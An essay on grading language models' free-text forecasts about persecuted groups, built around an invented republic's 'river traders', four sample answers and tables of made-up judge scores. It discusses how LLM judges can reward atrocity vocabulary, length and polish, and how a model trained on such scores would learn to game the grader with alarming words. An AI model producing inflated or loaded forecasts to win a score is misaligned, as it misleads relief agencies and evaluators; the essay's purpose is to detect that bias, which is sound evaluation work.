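# Scoring open-ended forecasts about persecuted groups without rewarding atrocity vocabulary

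## The forecasting task and why it is hard to grade

A social forecast predicts what will happen to a group in a described society within a stated period. To test how well a language model makes such forecasts, researchers can give it a short account of a society and ask it to write what happens next to one group. The answer is hard to grade when the group already faces discrimination, because a forecast full of words like "genocide", "ethnic cleansing", "dehumanisation" and "pogrom" can seem perceptive whether or not the events it predicts take place. A grader that rewards this atrocity vocabulary is measuring tone instead of the foresight the test was meant to measure.

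Inventing the group is useful because a model's training data probably includes what happened to a real minority in a real decade. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, warn that questions about known history make it hard to tell reasoning from memorisation, and they cite work showing that telling a model to pretend it does not know an outcome does not reliably work. They instead studied the Middle East conflict of early 2026, which began after the models' training data ended, but this works only until newer models are trained on accounts of the war. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used simulated worlds, which have no history to memorise. They ran a city-building game, a strategy game and a disease model up to a chosen moment, wrote a report on the state of each world, and asked models what would follow. They then replayed the worlds, usually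 1,000 times from each starting point, to see how often each event occurred. An invented republic also prevents memorisation, but it cannot be replayed, so whoever writes the test has to supply the right answer.

Even when a case is invented, it is still unclear what a good answer shows. In the text that models learn from, household registers and hostile newspapers presumably often appear near the word "genocide". A model may have learned how persecution tends to progress, or only which words occur together, and word association alone is enough for it to produce "genocide" when given those details. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models on prediction-market questions and called for benchmarks that separate recall from inference. Plain wording in the account helps with this. "Inspectors count households" gives a model a fact to reason from, while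 "the regime registers its victims" also reveals the outcome.

### The river traders

Take an invented republic and the following account of it.

> The republic bars river traders from owning boats, and most of them now hire boats from other citizens. Grain has been short since spring, and newspapers blame the traders. This month inspectors went door to door in the river towns and counted the traders' households. What will happen to the river traders in the next six months?

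The reference outcome, meaning the event or distribution over events against which a grader scores a forecast, has two parts here. The government introduces a pass system, so that traders need a permit to travel, and the traders lose their market licences. Four models might answer like this:

- **A, loaded and wrong.** "Genocide is coming. The dehumanisation of the river traders is complete, and within six months the regime will begin to exterminate them."
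- **B, plain and right.** "Officials will make the traders carry a pass to travel between towns. The market authority will cancel their licences."
- **C, loaded and right.** "In a sickening act of dehumanisation, officials will make the traders carry a pass to travel between towns. With the cruelty of a pogrom, the market authority will cancel their licences."
- **D, plain and wrong.** "The next harvest will end the shortage. Newspapers will lose interest in the traders, and the government will let them own boats again."

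B and C predict the same two events, so they should get the same score. Any difference between their scores is the vocabulary effect, the change in score when the wording becomes loaded but the predicted events stay the same. C must be worded carefully because "genocide" is the name of an event as well as a strong word, and using it could make C predict a massacre that B does not.

Neither A nor D predicts the pass system or the licences. A does predict that the traders' position will get worse. Whether that deserves partial credit depends on what counts as correct and on how rarely measures like these lead to mass killing within six months.

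A relief agency that acted on A would prepare for massacres while the traders were losing their livelihoods at the licence office. A reader who worries about persecuted groups may still find A alert and D callous, because a property ban, a press campaign and a household count resemble the early stages of some past atrocities. Some evidence from a different task suggests that models err in the same direction as A. In the city simulator, Lee and colleagues found that all 24 models overestimated rare events, with each model's average forecast between 0.05 and 0.30 when the true average was 0.015. The gap was smaller for more capable models, and part of it comes from choosing questions because the event was rare, since any imperfect forecaster tends to err upwards on such a set.

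### Three ways to score the answers

Event coding turns each answer into records of actor, action and target. Human or machine coders follow a codebook, which contains written definitions and rules for borderline cases. They assign each action to a behavioural category, which is defined by who does what to whom and has no moral or legal judgement in its name. B becomes two records: officials restrict the travel of river traders, and the market authority withdraws the traders' permission to sell. C yields the same two records, because "sickening" is not an actor, action or target. A yields a single record of the state killing traders, and the reference contains no such record. The hard part is writing the codebook, because somebody has to decide, for example, whether an identity card that police check at every bridge counts as a pass.

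An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another model's text, usually with a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry weights. In *FrontierScience* (2026), a test of expert-level science, each research question has a 10-point rubric divided into items that an answer either passes or fails. A judge model awards the points, and seven or more count as success. For the river traders, a rubric might offer five points for predicting travel permits and five for predicting the loss of licences. B and C would then earn ten points and the other two none, provided that the tone of the answers does not sway the judge. Blinding tries to prevent such bias by withholding from the judge any information that could cause it.

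The remaining method uses probabilities instead of prose. The test's author divides the possible outcomes into answer options (a partition), and the forecaster assigns a probability to each. The options cover different trajectories over the six months, including easing and no change. The probabilities are then scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the probabilities it actually believes. A model that gives mass killing a one-in-ten chance therefore gains nothing by writing 60 per cent for effect. Whoever wrote answer A would have to assign a probability to extermination, and a high one would have hurt their score when the passes arrived. The names of the options can still contain loaded words.

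### Why a name is easier to grade than a paragraph

Most forecasting tests avoid the problem by never asking for prose. Karkar and Chopra had their models answer yes or no and give a confidence between 0 and 1, which is enough for a typical prediction-market question. *OpenEP* (2024) was an early attempt to use open questions about how events would develop and what would result from them, with free-form text as the ground truth.

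The best-developed method for open questions keeps the answers very short. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 250,000 news articles into some 52,000 forecasting questions. Each answer comes verbatim from the article and is usually one to three words long. One question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. A second model grades forecasts by answer matching, which means it checks whether the forecast means the same thing as the reference answer, so "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" counts as "Geoffrey Hinton". Two matching models agreed on about 97 per cent of responses and were accurate at least 95 per cent of the time in manual checks.

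The forecaster also states a probability *q* that its answer is right. It scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer matches and −*q*² if it does not. If its real chance of being right is *p*, its expected score is 2*pq* − *q*², which is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the forecaster does best to state its confidence honestly. The expected score is then *p*², so it also does best to give the answer it thinks most likely.

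The case for matching rests on an earlier paper by the same group, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which compared several kinds of automatic grader with known correct grades. It measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On mathematics questions, the large model DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 when it judged answers unaided and 0.98 when it had the reference answer. A tiny model with the reference answer scored 0.97. On questions with answers in ordinary language, more than 80 per cent of the errors that leading models made as unaided judges were wrong answers marked right, the kind of error that would give answer A credit.

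Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found a similar result with 24 open-ended exam questions. The answer being graded explained 95.6 per cent of the variation in scores, and the model grading it explained 0.2 per cent. The official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect. This is encouraging for graders who have an official answer they can trust, but for an invented society the only official answer is the one its author wrote.

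Matching also requires a reference that identifies a single answer. For their comparison, Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a unique correct answer, which cut the ordinary-language sets by more than half. They did not test whether a model could get the matcher to accept vague or multiple answers. In the forecasting paper, Chandak and colleagues leave out long-form forecasts, "as it is unclear how to grade these".

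The river traders example shows why. "Yulia Svyrydenko" and every acceptable variant of it refer to the same person. "Officials will restrict the traders' movements" fits the pass system, but it would also fit a curfew or a closed river. It does not mean the same as the reference, but it is not wrong, and a matcher can only return yes or no. An answer that predicts the passes but omits the licences is half right. One that predicts both, and adds that the army will expel the traders from the capital, contains the whole reference plus a serious error. With answer C, the matcher has to determine whether "dehumanisation" is a further claim about the next six months or a comment on the claims already made.

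A single probability also doesn't suit a paragraph that makes several predictions. Suppose a paragraph makes five independent predictions, each with an 80 per cent chance of coming true. The chance that all five come true is about 33 per cent, so a careful and mostly accurate paragraph looks unlikely to be right if the grader treats it as one answer. A vaguer paragraph with a single safe prediction would look much better.

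Even the question can reveal the answer. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40 per cent of the questions they had selected contained the answer word for word, although their instructions forbade it, and that a model trained on the uncleaned questions got worse at forecasting. A filter can search for a name, but it is much harder to search an account of a society for phrasing that hints at what happened later.

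### Attempts at longer forecasts

Later work has not closed the gap. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) still grades forecasts on the Chandak dataset by answer matching. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) excludes narrative commentary that nobody can score. No published study appears to test any grader on forecasts about persecuted groups, so the evidence has to come from forecasts on other subjects.

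Chang, Tao and colleagues (2026) probably made the nearest attempt in *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting*. They had models write sets of ten short hypotheses about what would follow a news event, and scored each one by how close its embedding was to that of the real outcome. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. They also had a language model check the hypotheses for correctness. When they trained a model on closeness alone, it sometimes scored higher on a single round of guesses, but its output became repetitive and its language deteriorated. This suggests that scoring by closeness alone would be risky in the river traders case, where an answer about persecution in general may well be close to a reference answer about one particular persecution.

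Vague forecasts may also score well. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, asked models for up to five research ideas and had a judge model compare them with papers that appeared later. The Qwen2.5 models beat the better-known GPT-4.1. An assessment blind to the outcomes found that Qwen2.5 wrote broader forecasts, but it could not establish how much of the advantage came from breadth. The forecast "Pressure on the traders will grow" is similarly broad.

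Rubrics can be used to grade whole reports, but the grades depend heavily on what the rubric lists. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), a judge model grades written reports on company takeovers by how many risks and facts they cover that were discoverable when the deal was announced. This is a reasonable test of diligence, and it does not consider how the deal turned out. A similar rubric for the river traders might well include "recognises the danger of mass violence", and answer A would earn those points. It is also unsafe to assume that a judge model can grade long texts reliably, whatever the rubric. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) is a benchmark built to test whether it can.

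In their study of the 2026 war, Li and colleagues asked 42 questions that they could check against events and 5 open-ended exploratory ones. They declined to call the result a forecasting benchmark, partly because some developments were "not yet" rather than definitely "no". Answer A could be defended in the same way. If month six ends with passes and no killing, its defender can reply that the killing is still to come. A social forecast therefore has to state the period it covers, and a grader has to hold it to that period.

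## What counts as a correct forecast

The reference outcome for the river traders is only the test writer's own answer, so a model that scores well against it has guessed what the writer had in mind, which may differ from what governments do.

The author can base the reference on the history of a real society under a false name, on counts of what happened across many comparable societies, or on expert judgement. Each is better than one person's imagination, but each has a different weakness when the subject is persecution.

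### A real case in disguise

Each scenario describes a real minority up to a specific date in its history, with the names and places changed. What happened to the minority next is the reference outcome.

Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on how long one waits before scoring it. In 1962 a United Nations commissioner, Majid Rahnema, returned from Rwanda and warned of either the gradual extermination of most of the Tutsi minority or a slide into violence and possibly civil war. Mayersen's *On the Path to Genocide* traces what followed. There were massacres in 1963–64, though she does not class them as genocide. By the mid-1970s experts on Rwanda were predicting ethnic unity, and for much of the period before 1994 Rahnema looked alarmist. In 1994 the genocide killed close to a million Tutsi and moderate Hutu.

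Whether "extermination" is a correct answer in a forecasting test set in 1962 depends on the horizon. It is wrong at two years, when "massacres" is right, and still wrong at twenty. It is right at thirty-two years, though Mayersen asks whether even then it was foresight or an accident of history. The horizon also favours some kinds of answer over others. An office can issue passes within six months, but a catastrophe that builds over decades will usually fall outside that period. A test author should therefore fix the horizon before looking at how the case ended, and could reasonably ask for forecasts at several horizons.

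Historical cases are hard to disguise. A country with a Hutu-like majority, a Tutsi-like minority, a departing colonial power and armed exiles across the border is recognisably Rwanda even if the names are changed, and a model that recognises it can recall what happened, even when told to pretend otherwise. Changing more of the story, such as by removing the exiles and altering the economy, leaves less reason to think the real outcome would have followed. A sensible precaution is to ask the model, in a separate session, which country and decade the account resembles, and to drop the cases it identifies.

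Hindsight may bias the account itself. Valentino (2016), in *Triggers for Mass Killing*, a study for the US-backed Political Instability Task Force, notes that historians are more likely to record a small protest when they think it led to a massacre. He searched news reports from the time to reduce this bias. An author who works from histories of a genocide will pick up the details that later looked like warning signs and miss those that suggested a different outcome.

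Someone looking for a persecuted minority to disguise will think of the Ottoman Armenians, the Jews of Germany and the Tutsi. If a test used only those three cases and cut off each account just before the killing, a model could get full marks by predicting extermination every time.

### Persecutions that stopped short

Genocide scholars have had the same problem with their own samples. Straus (2012), in *Retreating from the Brink*, argues that theories of genocide cannot explain why some cases escalate and others with similar chances of escalating do not. He wants researchers to study the cases that did not escalate and what held violence back. Staniland, reviewing Straus's later book *Making and Unmaking Nations*, summarises the complaint that many existing explanations heavily overpredict genocide. On Straus's account, ideology supplies the foundations, but genocide follows only when the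 situation gives leaders incentives to escalate, so two governments could print the same newspapers about the same minority and only one go on to commit genocide.

Mayersen's history includes several crises that did not become genocides. Between 1894 and 1896, the Hamidian massacres killed more than a hundred thousand Ottoman Armenians but did not become an attempt to eliminate the whole minority. An invasion by Tutsi refugees in 1990 set off the events that led to the Rwandan genocide, but a similar invasion in 1963 did not. Improvements in a group's treatment can also mislead forecasters. The Armenians gained civil equality for the first time in Ottoman history only seven years before the genocide of 1915. A forecaster who predicted better legal treatment just before that reform would have been correct, but nobody should have taken the forecast as a promise of safety.

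The World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End*, a briefing on case studies from six countries and regions, finds that perpetrators usually want to gain or consolidate power, and reduce violence when that serves them better. In Guatemala, the mass killing of Maya people was concentrated between 1981 and 1983 and ended when the army had achieved its goals. "The killings will fall sharply" would have been a correct forecast, even though the survivors remained marginalised. In Papua, the Indonesian authorities allowed more cultural and political expression, sent in the military and tried to co-opt the local elite, all to quiet separatist hopes. A reference outcome that records only "better" or "worse" cannot capture this mix of concessions and control.

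Whether a case stopped short can itself depend on the threshold. Straus's book presents Côte d'Ivoire as a country that retreated from the brink of genocide, while Valentino's list of mass killings includes Côte d'Ivoire in 2010. Both can be right because Valentino's definition requires a thousand deliberate deaths among a distinct group of noncombatants but does not require intent to destroy the group. But a forecast of "mass atrocity" for that country would be right or wrong depending on which source the grader used.

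The best-known account of how persecution progresses is *The Eight Stages of Genocide* (Stanton, 1998), which lists classification, symbolisation, dehumanisation, organisation, polarisation, preparation, extermination and denial. Stanton later added discrimination and persecution. The river traders' situation closely matches the preparation stage, in which authorities identify the victims and expropriate their property. The republic has counted the traders' households and taken their boats. The next stage is extermination, so anyone who reads the list as a timetable will write answer A.

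Stanton calls the stages in his model of genocide "predictable, but not inexorable". He says that the process is not linear and that preventive measures can stop it at every stage, but also that earlier stages must logically precede later ones. The Perpetrator Studies Network, in its entry on *The Ten Stages of Genocide* (2023), notes that the word "stages" still implies a line, and that Stanton based the model on some of the most famous genocides in modern history. Bauer (2022), in *Koncepce genocidy*, reviews criticism of this and similar models and recommends building a better one. Burleson and Giordano (2016), in *Spatiality of the Stages of Genocide*, value stage models as a "structured and vetted approach" to studying how genocide unfolds in space and time, but their own case is the Armenian genocide, whose outcome is already known.

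Much of this dispute depends on whether the stages are read backward from mass killing or forward from earlier persecution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 governments register a minority and seize its property, and that four of them go on to mass killing. The stage model fits all four cases, since each passed through registration and seizure, but the chance that a government taking those steps will go on to mass killing is only 2 per cent. Stanton's rule that later stages need earlier ones does not give that probability. The model can therefore serve as a checklist of dangers, but it cannot supply a reference outcome. A grader who awards points for naming the next stage assumes that it will follow, which is what the forecast should establish.

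### How often mass killing begins

The estimate of future risk has to come from counts of past events. The Early Warning Project, run by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, ranks countries each year by their risk of a new intrastate mass killing. It defines an intrastate mass killing as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 noncombatants in their own country within a year because the victims belonged to a particular group. The project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) puts the average at one or two new episodes a year.

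The project covers 168 countries. One new episode a year gives each country an average annual chance of 1/168, or 0.6 per cent, and two give 1.2 per cent. The report also gives a historical rate of 1.4 per cent, so about 1 per cent a year is a fair round figure, or roughly half that over six months. A forecaster who knew only that a country was on the list, and who predicted a new mass killing there within six months, would be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

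Some countries have a risk far above the average. The project's 2025–26 list, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, ranks Burma/Myanmar first, followed by Chad, Sudan, India and Burkina Faso. According to The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities*, the estimate for India, published in December 2025, was a 7.5 per cent chance of a new mass killing before the end of 2026. So even for the country in fourth place, the project thought it more than 90 per cent likely that no new mass killing would begin in that period. In the previous year's edition, only Chad, Sudan, Myanmar and Pakistan had a two-year risk above 10 per cent.

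The ranking is still useful. When the project tested its model on years not used to build it, about two in three of the countries that went on to have a new mass killing were in the top 30. If two countries a year have a new mass killing, about 1.3 of them would be in the top 30, which gives each country in that group an average risk of a little over 4 per cent a year. Valentino describes the same pattern in the task force's models. Few mass killings happen outside the high-risk countries, but those countries stay high-risk for years, and most years pass without a mass killing.

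Valentino studied the 32 state-led mass killings that began from 1990 onwards, looking for events that might help predict their timing. A new national leader took power in 44 per cent of cases in the year before the killing began, compared with 16 per cent in the year before that and 9 per cent in the fifth year before. Coups and first rebel attacks also clustered in the final year. Large protests were common in all the periods, so they are a less useful signal. The river traders' republic has no new leader, no coup, no rebels and no mass protest, which is weak evidence against answer A. This evidence cannot be turned into a probability, because all 32 main cases ended in mass killing and Valentino coded only ten high-risk country-years for comparison that were not immediately followed by one.

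None of these rates is specific to the river traders. A country's rate covers a killing of any group within it, so the chance for one group picked at random must be lower. The traders' risk is presumably higher than a random group's, because they have already lost their boats and the press is hostile to them, but country-level rates can't be used to tell how much higher. The project's model does include the share of a population that faces discrimination. It leaves out dangerous speech, which might be a useful predictor, because suitable data do not exist.

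The definition excludes other outcomes that matter to a small group. If soldiers killed 400 of 3,000 traders, the project would not count this as a mass killing. The figures also cover only new episodes. Where a government is already killing members of a group, the project's estimate refers to a different perpetrator or a different victim group, so reading a low number as a sign that the present killing will stop would be a serious mistake.

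Counting persecuted groups instead of countries requires deciding which groups are comparable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two mass killings a year strike groups under legal restrictions like the traders'. If the world has 500 such groups, the annual rate is 0.4 per cent. If a stricter definition leaves 50 groups and still includes both killings, the rate is 4 per cent. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the definition, and an author can change the rate this way without meaning to. The class could be limited to trading minorities, to groups the state has counted, or to countries short of food. Each extra condition makes the cases more like the traders' but leaves fewer of them to count.

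Rates also change over time, so an average since 1960 may be too low for a bad decade. *Conflicts around the globe hit highest levels since World War II* (Akinwotu, 2026) reports that in 2025, massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher pushed one-sided violence in Africa, meaning the deliberate killing of civilians by organised groups, to its highest level since 1994. Because datasets of this kind record killings, they are a reasonable source for the chance that answer A comes true, but they cannot show how often a government that registers a minority goes on to require passes, cancel licences or drop the matter.

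### Asking experts

Experts can estimate what nobody has counted. An author could give the traders' account to twenty historians and political scientists, ask each for the probabilities of passes, expulsion, killings, easing and no change, and use the averages as the reference. The panel can also assess a fully invented society, so the forecaster has no real case to recognise.

Experts need to give probabilities, not just name the most likely outcome. If twelve of twenty experts name the pass system as most likely, that does not make its probability 60 per cent. All twelve might think it only slightly more likely than a curfew. The spread of their answers measures how much the experts disagree, and they can agree closely and still be wrong.

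The serious possibility here is that the experts agree because of what they have all read. Scholars of genocide have read many of the same books about the same catastrophes, and Mayersen notes that comparatively few studies of its causes include cases that did not end in genocide. A household count may remind all twenty experts of the same precedent, and a language model trained on those books would then match their forecasts and appear to have foresight. Experts can also share an optimistic association, as the predictions of unity in 1970s Rwanda show. The panel should include people who study ordinary discrimination, licensing and policing, and all its members should see a plainly worded account. The author can also ask the panel about some disguised real cases and check the answers against what happened.

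For an invented society, then, the reference will probably have to combine several sources. Counts of past cases can anchor the probability of mass killing, and experts can divide the remaining probability among less severe measures. Testing the experts on disguised real cases can show whether their estimates are reliable, provided the author chose the cases by how they looked at the cut-off date and not by how they ended. A score against this combined reference measures agreement with an informed estimate, not accuracy about the future, and anyone who publishes such scores should make that clear. Scoring one forecaster against the aggregate of other forecasters has the same limit.

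### Forecasts and warnings

Answer A may mean that the traders will die within six months, that they could die, or that somebody should act now in case they do. Graders easily confuse these meanings because "genocide is coming" can express any of them.

A claim about what happens next concerns events within the forecast horizon, and the reference outcome settles it. A claim about how bad things could become concerns the worst possible outcome, and a quiet six months doesn't refute it, since a 3 per cent chance of massacre is consistent with no massacre occurring. Whether a warning is justified depends on both the chance of harm and what is at stake. Stanton calls for a "Genocide Alert" at the preparation stage, before the extermination begins, with armed intervention in readiness if the political will exists. Someone could follow this rule for action while expecting most alerts to pass without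 a genocide.

Suppose a warning uses up 1 unit of a relief agency's money and credibility whether or not a mass killing follows, and prevents 100 units of harm if the killing would have happened. If the chance of a killing is *p*, the expected benefit of warning is 100*p* units, so the agency should warn whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. At 3 per cent it should warn, while expecting with 97 per cent confidence that no mass killing will occur. These numbers are invented, but whenever a warning could prevent far more harm than it causes, the risk of genocide can justify one even if "genocide" is the wrong answer to the question of what happens next.

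If a grader gives the most credit to the gravest prediction, the best strategy is to predict extermination for every group, regardless of the details in each account. Such forecasts are badly calibrated. Good calibration means that events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time, but a forecaster who is certain of extermination in every case will almost always be wrong. These forecasts also don't help the agency decide which of thirty groups to visit first.

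People who work on prevention reasonably reply that a false alarm wastes money and some trust, while a missed atrocity leaves thousands dead, so it seems wrong to score the two errors alike. Forecasts can also be too low. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025) reported that the 2026 forecasts from its conflict model, VIEWS, tended to be conservative. The predicted death toll for Sudan was below the roughly 7,200 deaths already recorded there in 2025, even though the prediction had more than doubled in a month.

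The difference in cost is real, but putting it into the accuracy score spoils the forecast. Suppose the scorer charges a forecaster the squared gap between the stated probability *q* and what happened, and multiplies the charge by 100 when an atrocity occurred. A forecaster who believes the chance is *p* then expects to pay

100*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

and pays least by stating

*q* = 100*p* / (100*p* + 1 − *p*).

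A forecaster who believes the probability is 3 per cent gets the best expected score by reporting 76 per cent. The increase reflects the agency's concern about missed atrocities rather than any new information about the society, which the forecast is supposed to describe.

The agency will then apply its own threshold and count the same harm twice. If the real chance is 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the agency's 1 per cent threshold, the weighted score encourages a forecaster to report 9 per cent, and the agency issues an unjustified warning. An unweighted score would have encouraged the forecaster to report 0.1 per cent. It would also have penalised a forecaster who said 0.1 per cent when the real chance was 3 per cent.

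Keeping the harm an error could cause out of the score also lets different people use the same forecast. An agency deciding whether to move grain to the river towns can act on a 1 per cent chance of killing. A government considering armed intervention should require a much higher probability, because the intervention itself may kill people. A probability that a grader has already inflated helps neither of them. It is also unclear whether more alarming forecasts would save more lives. The Early Warning Project writes that warnings of recent atrocities, including those against the Rohingya in Burma, did not prompt enough early action.

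A successful warning can prevent the event it describes and so be scored as a false alarm. This problem affects disguised historical cases, where outside pressure may have helped stop a persecution. The account should then include any pressure already under way at the cut-off date, so that the forecaster can allow for it. The problem does not arise in a wholly invented republic, because nobody there reads the forecast and intervenes. Testers can separately ask a model whether it would raise the alarm, with the consequences stated, and grade that decision apart from the forecast.

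## When loaded words earn credit they should not

If testers grade the decision to raise an alarm separately, the forecast score shouldn't depend on how alarmed an answer sounds. A tester can check this by having the same judge score answers B and C. Both predict the passes and the lost licences, but B uses plain words and C uses loaded ones. The vocabulary effect for that pair is C's score minus B's. If the judge gives B 7 out of 10 and C 9, the effect is 2 points. These scores are invented, as are all the judge scores for the river traders below.

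The loaded words may not account for all of those 2 points. C is also longer than B (31 words to 19), and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) says LLM judges are known to prefer longer responses, even when these are less clear or accurate. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, shows how to test for this bias by checking whether the gap between the model's score and the human score grows with the length of the answer. In the tutorial's simulated data, length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the model's.

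For the river traders, it is simpler to pad B: "Within the six months in question, officials will make the traders carry a pass to travel between towns. Within that same period of time, the market authority will cancel their licences." The padded version also has 31 words but adds no new prediction.

A judge may also reward polished writing. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed the scores that three readers gave to 30 Korean essays, some by students and some by language models. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more out of 100, and the criteria for correct spelling and suitable register accounted for 44.7 per cent of that gap. Those points may be deserved in a writing test, but in a forecasting test they would only reflect fluency, so both versions of a forecast should be equally well written.

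Severity is harder to separate from wording, because loaded words and grave events usually appear together. A judge may give more credit to a prediction of killing than to a prediction of permits even when both are written plainly. This severity effect is different from the judge's own harshness, which *A Framework of Construct-Irrelevant Variance for Contextualized Constructed Response Assessment* calls "judging severity". A harsh judge who takes 2 points off every answer does not change the difference between B and C.

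### Construct-irrelevant variance

Test designers call these unwanted effects construct-irrelevant variance, the part of the differences between scores that comes from something other than the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes it as reliable variance, meaning that it recurs, so asking the same judge again will not average it away. It can make scores too low, as when a test of subject knowledge is so wordy that poor readers fail it. It can also make them too high, which Messick calls "construct-irrelevant easiness". One of his examples is a reading test whose passage some candidates already know. A forecaster that has learned which words the judge scores highly has a similar advantage.

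Messick warns that people will disagree about what is irrelevant to a test. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American curriculum standards counted it as part of a broader "mathematical power". Similarly, recognising and naming moral gravity may be part of analysing persecution well, but it needs a separate score. A relief agency that sees only one number can't tell whether the forecaster earned it by predicting the passes or by expressing horror at them.

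### What a loaded word can predict

The argument for treating the vocabulary effect as error is short:

1. A forecast's score should depend only on the events it predicts.
2. Two answers can predict the same events in different words.
3. So if two such answers get different scores, the difference is error.

The purpose of the test determines what the score should depend on. The claim about different words is easier to dispute, because many loaded words have meanings that their plain substitutes lack.

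The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as any of five kinds of act, when the perpetrator intends to destroy all or part of a group defined by nationality, ethnicity, race or religion. A forecast of genocide therefore predicts an intention as well as an act, so it does not mean the same as "soldiers will kill 400 traders". The definition doesn't cover occupational groups, so the traders would qualify only if they were also, say, an ethnic minority. The five acts include preventing births and forcibly transferring children, so a forecast of genocide could come true without a massacre.

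"Ethnic cleansing" has no treaty definition, but it implies removing a group from an area by force or intimidation. A pogrom is a violent attack on a minority, usually by a mob. "Dehumanisation" is a looser term. *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) looks for signs of four components: very negative views of a group, denial of its members' agency, moral disgust and comparisons with vermin. Somebody could check a prediction of dehumanisation such as "Newspapers will call the traders rats", but not answer A's statement that "The dehumanisation of the river traders is complete".

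*Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that models expressed different political stances when the politically contested terms in its questions changed. The paper distinguishes this from a reaction to swapped synonyms, since contested terms can differ in meaning as well as tone. Some sensitivity to such words is therefore reasonable.

A scorer can account for a loaded word's meaning by crediting the word only for the actor, action, target and time that the answer specifies. This rule ignores intent, which is part of what "genocide" means, but nobody could reliably establish intent within six months. The Yugoslavia tribunal issued its first genocide conviction for the Srebrenica killings in 2001, six years after they took place.

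The rule gives fairly clear results even when the answer is the single word "genocide". The question supplies the target and the period, but the answer leaves open who will act and which of the five acts they will commit. If the reference outcome is the pass system, the answer earns no credit. It can't be defended by calling the passes an early step towards genocide, because it did not predict passes. If the army kills most of the traders, the answer earns some credit for the target and the broad kind of action, but less than answer A, which names the regime and extermination.

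Euphemism needs the same treatment. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes it as sanitised language for harsh realities. "The army will clear the river towns of traders" specifies an actor, an action and a target without using atrocity vocabulary, so it should earn the same credit as "the army will ethnically cleanse the river towns". "The authorities will resolve the trader question" sounds sinister but specifies no particular action, so it should earn no credit.

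In a test conversation from *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026), a user asks Grok 4 to tone down a summary of the Srebrenica genocide and mentions "the July 1995 killings" and "the Srebrenica events" as more neutral names. In a historical summary, both names omit the international courts' finding of genocide, but only "killings" describes what was done. Plain wording in a forecasting test should name the act without the judgement, as "killings" does.

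A program that counted keywords would group "There will be no genocide, and officials will only make the traders carry passes" with answer A because it contains the loaded word, even though it predicts no genocide. Conditional statements cause a similar problem. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat different countries, describes a judge model that compared two legal answers and rated one as more severe, partly because it explained when the abuses "could qualify as genocide". That rating is fair if the question is which answer treats the conduct as graver, but a forecaster who wrote the same explanation would not have predicted a genocide.

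Quotation is the remaining hard case. "A minister will tell a rally that the traders are vermin and that the nation must exterminate them" predicts a speech. The answer deserves credit if the reference includes such a speech, but not if the reference includes only a massacre, because it does not predict that anyone will act on the minister's words. The speech is still worth predicting, since Mendelsohn and colleagues note that vermin imagery played a prominent part in the genocides of the Jews and the Tutsi.

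### The two-by-two test

A tester can use answers A to D to compare the effect of wording with the effect of being right. Suppose a judge scores them out of 10 as follows.

| | Plain words | Loaded words | Gain from loaded words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right events** | B: 7 | C: 9 | 2 |
| **Wrong events** | D: 2 | A: 6 | 4 |

Loaded vocabulary raises the score by an average of ((9 − 7) + (6 − 2)) / 2 = 3 points. Predicting the right events raises it by an average of ((7 − 2) + (9 − 6)) / 2 = 4 points. This judge gives correct answers higher scores and ranks B above A, but wording affects its scores three-quarters as much as predicting the right events does.

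A forecaster who always uses loaded words but is right only one time in three averages (9 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 7, the same as one who always predicts the right events in plain words. Training a model on these scores would heavily reward it for using loaded words.

In this example, loaded words raise the wrong answer's score more than the right answer's, and there are reasons to expect the same from real judges. B already has 7 points and can gain only 3 more, while D could gain 8. C also gives the judge two concrete measures to check. A contains little besides alarming language, so a judge who wants to credit it for sensing danger has little else to weigh.

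But A and D also predict different events (extermination and relief), so part of the 4-point gap may be due to severity. To separate the effects of wording and severity, the tester needs a plain version of A: "Within six months the government will start killing the river traders, with the aim of killing them all." If the judge gives this version 3 points, the loaded words account for 3 of the 4 points and severity for the other 1, and the average vocabulary effect falls from 3 points to 2.5. The original four answers are fine for a quick look at a judge, but a published figure should come from pairs of answers that predict the same events.

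### Building many sets

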